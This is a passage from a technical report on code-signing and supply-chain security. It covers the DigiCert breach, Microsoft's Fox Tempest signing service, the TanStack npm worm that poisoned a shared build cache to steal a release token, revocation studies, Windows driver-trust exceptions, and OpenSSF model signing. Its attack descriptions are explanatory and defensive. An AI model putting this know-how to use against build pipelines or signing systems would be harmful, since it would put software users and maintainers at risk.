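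DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff viewing a customer's account, required a second login factor for administrative work, and restricted the file types customers can send. These changes close the route the attackers took. But a code that leaked another way would apparently still work for whoever had it, because none of the reported changes ties the code to the customer's device.

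On 30 April, an update to Microsoft's antivirus software, Defender, misidentified two DigiCert root certificates as malware and removed them from some Windows computers. Those computers could then no longer connect securely to websites that relied on those roots. SANS reports that Microsoft linked the error to the DigiCert breach, though heise online doubted the connection because the faulty update came almost two weeks after the last revocation. Whatever the cause, the disruption showed on a small scale why nobody wanted to respond to 60 bad certificates by distrusting the root above them.

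### Fox Tempest's signing service

Fox Tempest is Microsoft's name for a group that sold signatures to other criminals from at least May 2025. Customers uploaded their malware and got it back signed, so they did not have to buy and manage a certificate themselves. The service cost several thousand dollars, and those who paid more went to the front of the queue.

The signatures came from Artifact Signing, a Microsoft cloud service that holds the signing keys itself and signs files for software publishers who have passed an identity check. Its certificates last only 72 hours. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada to pass the check. *Disrupting Fox Tempest*, Microsoft's announcement of its lawsuit against the group, also mentions invented identities and impersonated organisations. The group set up hundreds of accounts and obtained more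 than 1,000 certificates. It did not need to steal a key, because the service signed whatever an approved account submitted.

One customer was a ransomware gang that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest. It bought advertisements that sent people searching for Microsoft Teams to a fake download page. The installer there had a valid signature, made with a certificate that Microsoft had issued, and it gave the gang remote access to the victim's computer. In some cases the gang then installed the Rhysida ransomware. Other customers disguised their malware as AnyDesk, PuTTY or Webex, programs that office workers might reasonably download.

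In May 2026 Microsoft seized the group's website, took hundreds of its virtual machines offline and announced that it had revoked over 1,000 certificates.

### Are 72-hour certificates a remedy?

Short certificate lifetimes do help against some kinds of abuse. In one case Walton traced, a CA issued a certificate on 11 April 2024, and malware signed with it appeared 15 days later. A different criminal group used the same certificate on 8 April 2025, two days before it expired. If the certificate had lasted only 72 hours, the second group would have needed a new one.

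Short-lived certificates also make revocation less disruptive. Ordinary code-signing certificates from DigiCert can now last up to 459 days, according to DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates*. Suppose a publisher releases a new version every day and someone steals its key. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the safe choice is to backdate the revocation to the day the certificate was issued, which could invalidate 459 releases. With 72-hour certificates, and a separate key for each, the same precaution would invalidate about three.

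Neither benefit did much to stop Fox Tempest, which could get another certificate whenever one expired. A thousand three-day certificates provide 3,000 days of validity, which would be enough to keep about eight valid at any moment during the year the service operated. The group got several certificates per account on average, so a false identity that passed the check once probably yielded more than one certificate.

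The expiry date also did little to stop malware that criminals had already signed and timestamped. Microsoft's evidence includes two certificates it first saw on 18 and 21 March 2026 and last saw on 11 May. Microsoft does not define a sighting, but files signed in March were probably still circulating more than seven weeks later. Microsoft therefore had to revoke the certificates even though most had already expired.

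A 72-hour certificate therefore works well against a stolen key but poorly against a customer using a false identity, so the provider also has to check identities well and close bad accounts quickly. Microsoft says it has strengthened its checks and that criminals have complained about losing access, but it has published no figures on how many false applicants the new checks catch. It also saw Fox Tempest try to move its customers to another company's signing service. A reseller can send the same forged papers to several providers and succeed if any one of them fails to check carefully.

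### Build provenance and the SLSA levels

Build provenance, a signed record of how a file was made, also makes stolen keys less useful. Most software now includes free libraries that volunteers and companies publish on public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A library's maintainers usually keep its source code on GitHub. When they approve a change, GitHub can run an automated job, called a workflow, that tests the code, builds a package and publishes it to the registry.

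A workflow used to need a long-lived password for the registry, which thieves could steal. Now GitHub can give each job a temporary identity token, a signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to. npm accepts the token in place of a password. Sigstore, a free signing service, also accepts it and issues a short-lived certificate that names the workflow. The job uses this certificate to sign the package's provenance, so the maintainers have no permanent signing key to protect.

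How far the provenance record can be trusted depends on the build system, which the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades. Build Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and provenance that recipients can authenticate. This helps against impostors, because someone who publishes a package under a confusingly similar name cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository.

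Build Level 3 adds isolation. A platform at this level must guarantee, among other things, that

- one build cannot put false entries into a cache that another build uses (a cache is a store of files kept to save downloading them again);
- a build cannot reach the platform's own secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- one build cannot affect the environment of a later one.

According to SLSA, the recipient at Level 2 trusts every developer who can influence the build, because the build's own code runs close to the system that produces the record. At Level 3, the recipient trusts the platform.

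### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. One of them, react-router, gets more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two for each. All 84 had valid provenance naming TanStack's real repository and release workflow.

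The attacker never had permission to change TanStack's code. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and one of TanStack's workflows automatically ran proposed code to measure its effect on the package's size. That workflow shared a cache with the release workflow. The attacker proposed a change whose code altered the cache, and withdrew it soon afterwards, but the altered files stayed. About eight hours later, a maintainer approved an ordinary fix from someone else, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the attacker's code from the cache, and that code obtained the job's identity token and used it to publish directly to npm.

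The malware had broken the tests, so the workflow skipped the publishing step that TanStack's maintainers had written, and GitHub recorded the run as a failure. The same thing happened in a second run, started by another ordinary fix. According to TanStack's account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, nobody stole an npm password or altered the release workflow.

The maintainers had no alert for unexpected releases. An outside researcher told them of the attack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious version appeared. They think they were lucky, because an attacker who had not broken the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

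### The spread to Mistral

The malware was a worm. On each computer that installed an affected package, it collected passwords and keys and looked for other packages the victim maintained, so it could publish infected versions of those too. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counted 404 malicious versions of more than 170 packages across the whole wave. The same malware reached the two OpenAI employees' computers.

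Attackers published malicious versions of Mistral's npm and PyPI packages in the French AI company's name. The packages are libraries for calling Mistral's models and contain no model weights. Each set of malicious versions was available for about three hours. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) reports that the company's investigation traced the attack to one developer's device and found no impact on its infrastructure. The npm versions did not work because they tried to run a missing file. The PyPI version contained working malware, which ran on Linux as soon as a program loaded the library.

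GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) states that Mistral's repository had no source version matching the PyPI release and no record of a workflow run for it. The upload had bypassed Mistral's normal release process. A user who required provenance showing that each release came from that process would have had a reason to reject this one, but would have accepted the malicious TanStack packages.

### Did the packages meet Level 3?

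Several reports, including one from StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for GitHub workflows, said the TanStack packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. That would have meant that SLSA's strictest build level had failed. SLSA disputes the Level 3 label, saying that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that the attack broke all three of the isolation rules listed above. It argues that a Level 3 platform would have kept the attacker's files out of the release job's cache.

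SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but it seems to be right about the label. The framework explicitly forbids one build from poisoning another's cache, and GitHub let that happen. The confusion is understandable because the same platform can provide either level. A workflow on GitHub can reach Level 3 if developers hand the build to a separate shared workflow that they do not control. A valid signature on the provenance does not show which level a package got, so the recipient has to know how the build system works.

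Level 3 would have stopped the attack as it was carried out, because it would have blocked the route through the cache that every later step depended on. The attacker might still have found another way in, for instance through a malicious version of a library that TanStack's build downloads. Isolation between builds doesn't stop harmful code that a build openly fetches as a dependency.

StepSecurity and SLSA largely agree on the more important point, that provenance identifies the pipeline that produced a package but does not show whether the pipeline was working as intended.

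### What provenance proves

A programmer who sees valid provenance on a TanStack package would like to conclude that the package is safe to install. That conclusion needs at least six premises:

1. The signature on the provenance is valid, and the record contains the hash of this package.
2. Sigstore issued the signing certificate to someone who presented a genuine token for TanStack's release workflow.
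3. Only the steps that TanStack's maintainers wrote could use that token.
4. The package was built from the source named in the record, and nothing undeclared affected the build.
5. The named source, with the outside libraries it depends on, is what the maintainers meant to release.
6. What the maintainers meant to release is harmless.

The programmer's computer can check the first two premises, and on 11 May both were true. The third was false because the attacker's code used the token, and the fourth was false because the build had loaded files from a poisoned cache. Level 3 is meant to support these last two premises, but the programmer must then trust the platform's design and whoever assessed it, because checking the signature cannot confirm that builds were isolated.

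The fifth premise seems to have held for TanStack's own code. The two fixes that started the release runs were ordinary, and the attacker's code never entered the main branch. Provenance provides some evidence about this premise because it identifies the source, but someone still has to review that source. Provenance provides no evidence about the sixth premise. The fifth would be harder to check for a trained model, since training data is much harder to review than source code.

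SLSA describes the TanStack provenance as accurate evidence about a compromised build. The provenance correctly identified GitHub's machine, TanStack's repository and the release workflow. But the workflow's own steps had not produced and published the package, as most people would take such a record to mean. The attacker's code had been running on the same machine at the same time. An AI agent hijacked after proving its identity would raise the same difficulty, since its credentials would still be genuine.

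### Isolated builders and source attestations

An isolated builder is the remedy that best fits the TanStack attack, because it would have kept the outsider's files away from the release job and prevented the build from accessing the signing identity. Projects would still have to trust someone. As SLSA acknowledges, GitHub's shared workflows move that trust from each project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow. That is probably an improvement, because fewer people control shared workflows and they have more reason to be careful, but a successful attack on them would affect many projects at once.

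Source attestations are signed records of who made a change to the source code, who reviewed it, and whether the repository's protections were on. SLSA 1.2, the latest version, has a separate track for them. They make it harder to slip bad code past reviewers or to use a maintainer's stolen account. They would probably not have caught the TanStack attack, because the source that the workflow was supposed to build had come in through the normal process. An accurate attestation would have confirmed this, so the malicious packages would have passed this check too.

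Each extra kind of record also gives recipients more to check, and few organisations can check every record for every library they use. SLSA lets a trusted verifier check them all and sign a short summary. This is practical, but it adds another signature, which is reliable only if the verifier checks the records carefully and protects its key.

### Independent rebuilds

A rebuilder rebuilds the package from the same source on its own machines and publishes the result. The poisoned cache existed only in TanStack's GitHub repository, so a rebuild elsewhere would have produced a clean package. If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file, anyone can compare the two versions and treat a difference as a warning. Of the remedies SLSA discusses, rebuilding relies least on the original publisher's build system.

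Rebuilding from source has practical limits. Many builds are not reproducible, because they include dates or depend on the order in which files load. A rebuild uses the same source, so it would also reproduce any malicious code there. Rebuilding also takes time, and the worm did its damage within hours, so a rebuild would have protected only users who waited for it before installing anything new.

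This remedy is mostly impractical for large AI models. Rebuilding the weights would mean repeating the training run, which few outsiders could afford. Even if everyone had been honest, the repeated run would usually produce slightly different weights because of small differences in the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic.

### Monitoring and removal

SLSA notes that both malicious batches came from workflow runs that ended in failure. Nobody had set up an alert for packages published during a failed run, though doing so would have taken little effort. Such an alert would have gone off within minutes and, according to SLSA, could have shortened the exposure by hours.

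The timeline suggests that an alert would have had a smaller benefit, at least in this case. GitHub marked the first run as failed eight seconds after the first malicious version appeared, and the outside researcher contacted the maintainers about half an hour later. An alert could have saved most of that half hour, and a very quick response might have prevented the second batch. But the alert would have fired only because this attacker broke the tests. TanStack's maintainers proposed more general measures that a careful attacker would find harder to avoid. They suggested detecting packages published from anywhere other than the intended step, or having a person approve each release.

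Most of the delay came after the warning. To prevent one person from breaking thousands of programs, npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, and this rule applied to nearly all the affected packages. The maintainers could only deprecate the malicious versions, which warns users but does not stop them from installing, and wait for npm's security staff to remove the files. The maintainers estimated that this added hours during which anyone could still install the malware with its valid provenance.

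## Measurements of revocation: why stolen certificates keep working

npm took hours to remove TanStack's malicious packages, which is fast compared with how long CAs have usually taken to revoke certificates that criminals were using. Revocation protects people only if somebody discovers the misuse, the CA picks a revocation date that covers the malware, and the news reaches every computer that checks the signature. Kim and colleagues followed Windows certificates through this whole process in *The Broken Shield*, and found failures at every step.

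### How the researchers collected their data

The researchers extracted 145,582 code-signing certificates from signed files. Nearly all appeared in a collection belonging to the antivirus company Symantec. Most certificates contained the web address of a revocation list, and 215 of these lists dealt only with code signing.

Each entry on a list gives the date from which signatures stop being valid, but not the day the CA added the entry. If a CA revokes a certificate in June and dates the revocation to March, someone who reads the list in July sees only the March date. The researchers therefore downloaded the lists every day from 16 April to 10 September 2017 and recorded 2,617 new entries. They then looked for malware signed with the certificates in those entries, using Symantec's records and VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with dozens of antivirus programs.

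### Estimating how many certificates go unnoticed

The researchers estimated how many certificates criminals were using, including those nobody had found, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one company knows of 100 certificates used on malware, a second knows of 80, and 20 are on both lists. The second company has found 20 of the first company's 100, so it probably finds about a fifth of all such certificates. Its 80 would then be a fifth of the total, which comes to 400. In general, if the two lists have n1 and n2 certificates and share p of them, the estimated total is n1 × n2 / p.

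The study estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 unrevoked certificates were in use on malware at any one time. That was on average 2.74 times as many as Symantec and VirusTotal had seen between them.

The true number was probably higher. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but security companies share malware samples, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. Certificates used only in a few targeted attacks might not have appeared on either list.

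### How long revocation took

The researchers could measure the delay for 254 certificates, from when malware signed with the certificate first appeared to when the CA published the revocation. The average delay was 171.4 days, and the longest was 1,553 days. The median was 38 days, so a minority of very slow cases pulled up the average. Even 38 days was much longer than industry rules allowed. At the time, a CA had seven days to revoke a certificate after someone reported that it had signed malware, unless the owner gave a good reason for delay.

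The CAs may not deserve all the blame, because the clock started when the malware appeared and not when somebody told the CA about it. On the other hand, the figures leave out every certificate that the CAs never revoked. An earlier study by the same group did include these, and estimated that 80% of compromised certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after their first use on malware. (The match between 5.6 months and 5.6 years is a coincidence, but it makes the two findings easy to confuse.)

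### A worked example of the revocation date

Suppose a CA issues a certificate to a publisher on 10 January, and the publisher signs version 1.0 of its program on 1 February. Someone steals the key on 15 March and signs malware with it on 20 April. Antivirus companies spot the malware on 28 April, but nobody tells the publisher, which releases version 1.1 on 10 May. The CA revokes the certificate on 5 June, 38 days after the malware was spotted.

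All three files have trusted timestamps, and each stays valid only if its timestamp is earlier than the revocation date:

| File | Timestamp | Revocation dated 5 June | Revocation dated 15 March | Revocation dated 10 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 February | Valid | Valid | Fails |
| Malware | 20 April | Valid | Fails | Fails |
| Version 1.1 | 10 May | Valid | Fails | Fails |

The June date breaks no honest software, but it leaves the malware valid.

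Revoking the certificate from the March date invalidates the malware's signature and keeps version 1.0 valid, but it also invalidates version 1.1, because nothing in the signature distinguishes the publisher from the thief. If investigators wrongly choose 1 May, the malware's signature stays valid and version 1.1 still fails.

Dating the revocation to 10 January, the day the certificate was issued, stops the malware no matter when the key was stolen, but it also breaks both versions of the legitimate program. DigiCert used the issue date as the revocation date for the 60 certificates it revoked in April 2026.

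A file with no timestamp fails under all three dates, because nothing shows that its signature is older than the revocation. Before 5 June, the malware's signature was valid everywhere, so none of the dates helps people who ran it then.

### How CAs chose the date

CAs usually chose a revocation date that left at least some legitimate software valid. Kim and colleagues found 5,410 revoked certificates in their collection, and CAs had dated 82.8% of the revocations later than the day of issue. DigiCert was more cautious than most, but still used the day of issue for only 161 of its 488 revocations. For 132 certificates, the CA chose a date after the certificate expired. Such a revocation has no effect on a timestamped file, because a valid timestamp must predate the certificate's expiry.

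To find wrong revocation dates, the researchers needed to know when criminals had signed their malware, but they had signing information for only 38.3% of the files they looked up. Among 891 certificates with a revocation date later than the day of issue, they found 45 where the CA had set the date too late, which left 250 malicious files with valid signatures. In the paper's summary, the researchers give higher figures, 62 certificates and 402 files, without explaining the difference.

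By either count, most dates were early enough for the malware the researchers could see, but some were far too late, the worst by 1,019 days. The true error rate is probably higher, because a date that looks right can prove wrong when someone finds an older malicious file.

### Getting the news to every computer

Revoking a certificate, even with the right date, doesn't protect a computer that never receives the revocation. The study found 788 certificates that contained no address for either a revocation list or an online status service, so a computer couldn't check whether they had been revoked. Thawte, one of the larger CAs, had issued 676 of these before 2003, but another CA issued one to Huawei as late as 2014. All 788 had expired, so nobody could use them to sign new files, but the signatures on old, timestamped malware could remain valid.

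Other certificates gave addresses that no longer worked. The researchers found 13 lists that they could never download and 15 online servers with similar problems. AOL, a former CA, no longer maintained its servers. A reseller had stopped selling certificates and let its domain lapse, and the domain was for sale.

CAs also deleted revocations they should have kept. The researchers found 278 entries that had disappeared from 18 revocation lists. One CA explained that its system had removed entries once the certificates expired. A timestamped program can remain valid after its certificate expires, so removing the entry can make malware signed with a revoked certificate valid again. The same practice does little harm on the web, where browsers reject expired certificates. The CA fixed the fault after hearing from the researchers.

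In 19 cases, the CA's revocation list showed a certificate as revoked while its online service reported the same certificate as good. Windows checked the online service first and did not then check the list, so it showed malware signed with these certificates as valid.

When Windows could not determine a certificate's status, it generally assumed the certificate was valid, although industry rules required software to treat the file as unsigned. Kim and colleagues recommended that Windows follow the stricter rule. This would have closed several of the gaps they found, but it would have caused trouble for people working offline, and a failure at one CA could have made legitimate programs around the world appear unsigned.

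Even when Windows detected that a program's certificate had been revoked, users could still run the program. Windows treated the file as unsigned and displayed a warning about an unknown publisher, which users could ignore.

Software makers can avoid many of these faults by sending out their own lists of distrusted certificates, as the browsers did within hours for eMudhra's weak keys. Microsoft can do the same for Windows. WinFuture's *Windows entzieht weiteren eMudhra-Zertifikaten das Vertrauen* (2026) reported that Microsoft planned to remove further eMudhra certificates from its trust lists on 16 November. This works well for a few CAs whose failures make the news, but it is harder for thousands of individual publishers' certificates, many of which are being misused without anyone noticing.

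### How criminals get their certificates

For the group's earlier study, *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras went through more than 150,000 malware samples from a 2014 dataset and found 325 with some kind of signature, as Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure* reports. Only 189 of these were validly signed, according to Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*, and the other 136 had malformed signatures. Even a malformed signature could help malware avoid detection, because many antivirus programs skipped signed files to save time. CAs had not revoked two thirds of the compromised certificates in that study, and Kim and colleagues gave this as a motive for their work on revocation.

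Criminals can also buy certificates. Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, studied four leading sellers. Ordinary certificates cost $350 to $1,000, and those with Extended Validation, a stricter identity check, cost $1,600 to $3,000. About 60% of the compromised certificates in their data signed malware within a month of being issued. Keys stolen from legitimate companies would probably belong to certificates of all ages, so such quick use suggests that criminals obtained many of these certificates specifically to sign malware.

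A CA can safely date the revocation to the day of issue if a criminal controlled the certificate from the start, as with DigiCert's undelivered certificates. But it is hard to tell whether that happened or the key was stolen later.

The largest recent study shows how difficult that can be. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, analysed more than 3.2 million signed malicious files collected up to 2024. They found 23,252 certificates from publicly trusted CAs and tried to work out how criminals had obtained each one. They succeeded for only 602:

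| How criminals obtained the certificate | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stole the key or got into the signing computer | 284 |
| Impersonated a real company or person | 193 |
| Invented an identity | 125 |
| Unknown | 22,650 |

Stolen keys were therefore the largest known group, but nobody can say what share of all misused certificates they make up.

Zhao and colleagues also found that CAs had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates that signed malware in their dataset. Some of the rest may not have needed revoking, because the dataset includes thousands of certificates that criminals had copied from other people's software. Copying a certificate this way produces an invalid signature and is not the owner's fault. Even so, such a low figure makes it unlikely that revocation deals with most misuse.

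The study found that revocation can also fail because a CA needs a valid certificate of its own to sign its revocation lists and online answers. Once that certificate becomes invalid, the CA may be unable to revoke the older certificates that depended on it, even when it knows that criminals are using them. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates".

The other reason is that a criminal can hold several certificates under the same name or slightly different spellings of it, from one CA or from several. Revoking one certificate leaves the others valid. The researchers documented 315 cases in which malware escaped revocation this way. CAs revoked the related certificates after the researchers reported them.

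### What has changed since 2018

The CA/Browser Forum has since tightened its rules on most of these points. The change most relevant to the worked example concerns the dates in a revocation list entry. Each entry has a revocation date and can also include the date the key was compromised. A CA could therefore record the theft in one field and the day of the revocation in the other, and software that read only one field might use the wrong date. Since July 2022, the Forum has required the two dates to match for code signing.

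Nobody has repeated the 2017 measurements of revocation delay since the hardware rule of June 2023 and the stricter revocation rules of April 2024 took effect. Zhao and colleagues' data stop in 2024, so they cover little more than a year of the hardware rule, and most of their files predate it.

Certificate authorities still need to keep old revocations on their lists, even though certificate lifetimes have been limited to 460 days since March 2026, because the signature on timestamped malware can remain valid after the certificate expires.

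The most important recommendation from 2018, a transparency log for code signing, has not become a requirement. Kim and colleagues proposed that publishers also record in the log the hash of each program they sign and release. The log would expose forged signatures and give investigators a much better idea of when the misuse began, which would help them choose the revocation date.

### Why the Windows kernel ignores revocation

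The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the computer. Drivers often run inside it, so a malicious driver can hide files or shut down antivirus software. Since Windows Vista, 64-bit Windows has required a trusted signature on every kernel driver.

The kernel doesn't check revocation lists, as the security company Huntress explains. Some drivers load early in startup, before the computer has a network connection, and extra checks would slow startup.

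That does not explain why the kernel couldn't use a list already stored on the computer. Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe* describes a 2021 test of this by researchers at the antivirus company Avast. They put the relevant revocation list into the Windows certificate store, installed a malicious driver with a revoked certificate and restarted the computer. The driver still loaded. The researchers suspected that Microsoft had left out the check to keep startup fast, but couldn't confirm this.

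Avast found the malware's driver signed with three different certificates, all of them revoked. One CA dated its revocation one second after the certificate became valid, which should have invalidated every signature made with it. Another certificate was issued in March 2011, and its CA revoked it within a month. Avast still encountered files signed with that certificate 10,500 times over the following years, and about three quarters of them were drivers. Somebody used it to sign a driver as late as May 2021, ten years after its revocation.

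In these cases the CA revoked the certificate quickly, but the revocation had no effect because the software that verified the signature did not check revocation status. The same could happen with any file that a machine verifies offline, including model weights loaded from a local disk.

### Exceptions for old drivers

The kernel also accepts many drivers whose certificates have expired, partly because of timestamps and partly because Microsoft had made exceptions for old drivers.

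Originally, driver makers signed their own drivers. Outside CAs issued the certificates under a scheme called cross-signing, in which Microsoft vouched for the CA and the CA vouched for the driver maker. In 2016, with version 1607 of Windows 10, Microsoft began to require that makers submit new drivers to Microsoft for checking and signing. Drivers already in use would have failed the new rule, so Cisco Talos, a security research group, lists three exceptions. Windows would still accept a cross-signed driver if

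- the computer had been upgraded from an earlier version of Windows;
- Secure Boot, a feature that checks the software that starts the computer, was off;
- the driver's certificate dated from before 29 July 2015.

The last exception was meant for old drivers, but it depended on the age of the certificate. In 2023 Talos reported that attackers had used it to load thousands of new malicious drivers. The attackers signed the drivers with old certificates and falsified the signing dates to make them appear to be from before the deadline. Talos found more than a dozen suitable certificates, with their keys, on a public website. Some came from files leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments.

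An old key that its owner no longer uses can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a new one, because the owner has little reason to guard it and it may work for signing drivers when a recent key would not. Microsoft responded to the report by blocking all the certificates Talos had identified.

The 2022 theft from the chip maker NVIDIA shows the same problem. Intruders published two of the company's code-signing certificates with their keys, and malware signed with them soon appeared. Zhao and colleagues list the case alongside Stuxnet as a notable theft of signing keys. Windows could still accept drivers signed with the certificates even though both had already expired, which in most settings would have made them useless for signing anything new. Microsoft could not have rejected everything with NVIDIA's signature without serious disruption, since many PCs depend on NVIDIA's graphics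 drivers.

### The EnCase driver

In early February 2026, Huntress responded to a break-in where attackers had used a stolen remote-access login to enter a company's network. They ran a program that tried to shut down security software, with 59 processes on its target list. Windows normally stops ordinary programs from doing this, but the attackers' program got around the protection by installing a driver from EnCase, which forensic investigators use to examine computers. Huntress stopped the intrusion before the attackers could deploy ransomware.

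The driver in this case was genuine, and its publisher, Guidance Software, had signed it with its own key. It was designed to be able to end any process. Its certificate dated from December 2006 and expired in January 2010, and the CA later revoked it. Windows still loaded the driver because the certificate was old enough for the 2015 exception, the driver had a timestamp from before the expiry date, and the kernel did not check for revocation.

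Huntress puts much of the blame on the missing revocation check, but adding one might not have been enough. The publisher signed the driver while its certificate was valid, like version 1.0 in the worked example. If the CA had dated the revocation after the driver's timestamp, the driver would have remained valid even on a computer that checked for revocation. Revocation would have stopped the driver only if the CA had dated it before the timestamp, and that could have broken other software the publisher had signed.

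### Block lists and their limits

Microsoft's substitute for revocation in the kernel is the Vulnerable Driver Blocklist, a list of drivers that Windows should refuse to load. The list identifies drivers by their hashes, so it can block one dangerous driver without affecting anything else from the same publisher. That makes it well suited to cases like EnCase. The attackers couldn't give the driver a new hash without breaking its signature.

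A list of hashes is much less effective against a stolen key, because a thief can sign a slightly different driver each time. Microsoft then has to block the certificate, as it did after Talos's report, and faces the old problem that the certificate may also have signed legitimate software.

The list also depends on someone finding a bad driver and reporting it. According to Huntress, Microsoft updates the list with each major Windows release, usually once or twice a year, so an attacker may have months to use a driver after it is discovered. Talos adds that the list mainly covers legitimate drivers with flaws, and warns against relying on it to stop drivers written as malware.

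Microsoft has another list of revoked drivers, Driver.STL, and updates it through Windows Update. Microsoft says that nobody can turn this list off or remove it. After reports from Sophos, Trend Micro and Cisco, Microsoft added malicious drivers to the list that had all passed the central checks in its own certification programme.

Since a 2022 update to Windows 11, Windows has applied the Vulnerable Driver Blocklist by default on computers with the memory integrity setting turned on, but many computers have had that setting off. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft Will Soon Enable Memory Integrity Protection on Eligible Windows 11 PCs*, reported in September that Microsoft was preparing to turn it on more widely.

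Stricter kernel protection can do serious harm when it goes wrong. KBY Technologies' *PxHlpa64.sys Windows 11 Boot Loop* reports that in December 2026 Microsoft confirmed that an old driver left behind by disc-burning software could stop some Windows 11 computers from starting. This happened when virtualization-based security, the feature on which memory integrity relies, was on. The fault did not involve signatures, but it helps explain Microsoft's caution, since a mistake with a driver can make the whole computer unusable, while wrongly blocking an app affects only that app.

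### Microsoft ends default trust in old drivers

In March 2026 Microsoft announced that Windows would stop trusting cross-signed drivers by default. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, says the company did this because CAs had vetted driver makers to varying standards, the cross-signing scheme gave no assurance that the drivers themselves were safe, and driver makers had to protect their own keys, which led to thefts. Microsoft had closed the scheme in 2021 and all its certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted many drivers signed under it.

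Microsoft introduced the new policy in the April 2026 update for recent versions of Windows 11 and for Windows Server 2025. It allows drivers that Microsoft has certified and signed, plus a list of reputable older ones. Microsoft chose those older drivers using two years of data on which drivers people's computers loaded. An old driver used to load unless Microsoft had blocked it, but now it must be on the approved list.

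Before enforcing the policy on a computer, Windows runs an evaluation in which it records the drivers it would have blocked but lets them load. On Windows 11, the evaluation lasts for at least 100 hours of use and three restarts. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* explains that if a driver breaks the rules during this time, the count of hours and restarts goes back to zero.

This protects people who depend on an old printer or specialist device, because their computers will keep working. But a computer that regularly loads one unapproved driver will never finish the evaluation, and it will keep accepting other old drivers, including malicious ones. People with the oldest equipment may therefore get no benefit from the change. The policy does not cover computers running Windows 10.

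On a computer that does enforce the policy, Windows should refuse the EnCase driver unless Microsoft has put it on the approved list. It should also refuse a new malicious driver signed with one of the old leaked keys, whatever date the attacker gives it. Attackers would then need a driver that Microsoft has signed, and the drivers Microsoft had to add to Driver.STL show that some attackers have managed to get one.

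## What a model signature covers

AI developers have begun to sign model files much as publishers sign apps and drivers. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and released the first stable version of their signing software in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the file format as a standard separate from that software, so that others could write compatible tools.

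### From a folder of files to one signature

A downloaded model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that describes the model's layers and their sizes, and a tokenizer that turns text into the numbers the model works on. The wrong tokenizer can ruin a model's output even if its weights are intact, so a useful signature has to cover the whole folder.

A publisher could sign each file separately, but then someone could combine files from different releases and every signature would still pass. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as one reason for a new format. Packing the folder into a single block and signing that would prevent such mixing, but a recipient who needed one file would have to download and check all of them. OMS signs a list of the files instead:

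1. The signer's software computes a hash of each file.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.
5. The recipient's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again, and compares the results with the signed list.

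For very large models, the software can split files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel. The default piece is one gigabyte, so a two-terabyte model would have about 2,000 pieces. At 32 bytes per hash, the manifest would contain about 64 kilobytes of hashes. The signer only has to apply the signing key to the manifest, not to the weights.

### Three changes to a toy model

The toy signature from the start of this report shows how the format works. Its hash is the sum of the bytes, modulo 33. The public key is n = 33 and e = 3, and the private key is d = 7.

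| File | Bytes | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 12, 7, 20 | 6 |
| Configuration | 5, 9 | 14 |
| Tokenizer | 30, 8, 2 | 7 |

The manifest lists these three hashes. Its own hash is 6 + 14 + 7 = 27, and the signature is 27^7 mod 33 = 3. The recipient computes 3^3 mod 33 = 27 and accepts the manifest. (A real manifest includes the file names, and the signature covers those too.)

Suppose someone changes the second byte of the weights from 7 to 8. The signature on the manifest still passes because the manifest hasn't changed, but the weights now hash to 7 while the manifest lists 6, so the comparison fails. If the tamperer also changes the 6 in the manifest to a 7, those two values match, but the manifest's own hash becomes 28. The old signature is then no longer valid, and making a new one requires the private key.

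Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the version that was still the latest in mid-2026. When Red Hat's engineers used an earlier version to check a signed model after deleting its configuration file, the software reported "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". Changing a byte causes the same kind of error. The wording is a little misleading because the signature is still valid and it is the files that have changed. Since version 1.1.0, the message has also included details of the cause, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

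If someone adds a script to the folder without changing the three original files, the recomputed list has four entries and the signed list has three, so verification fails by default. This matters because some model folders include code that runs when a program loads the model. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore unsigned files, which would let the same folder pass. NVIDIA also uses OMS for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends the strict check for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files.

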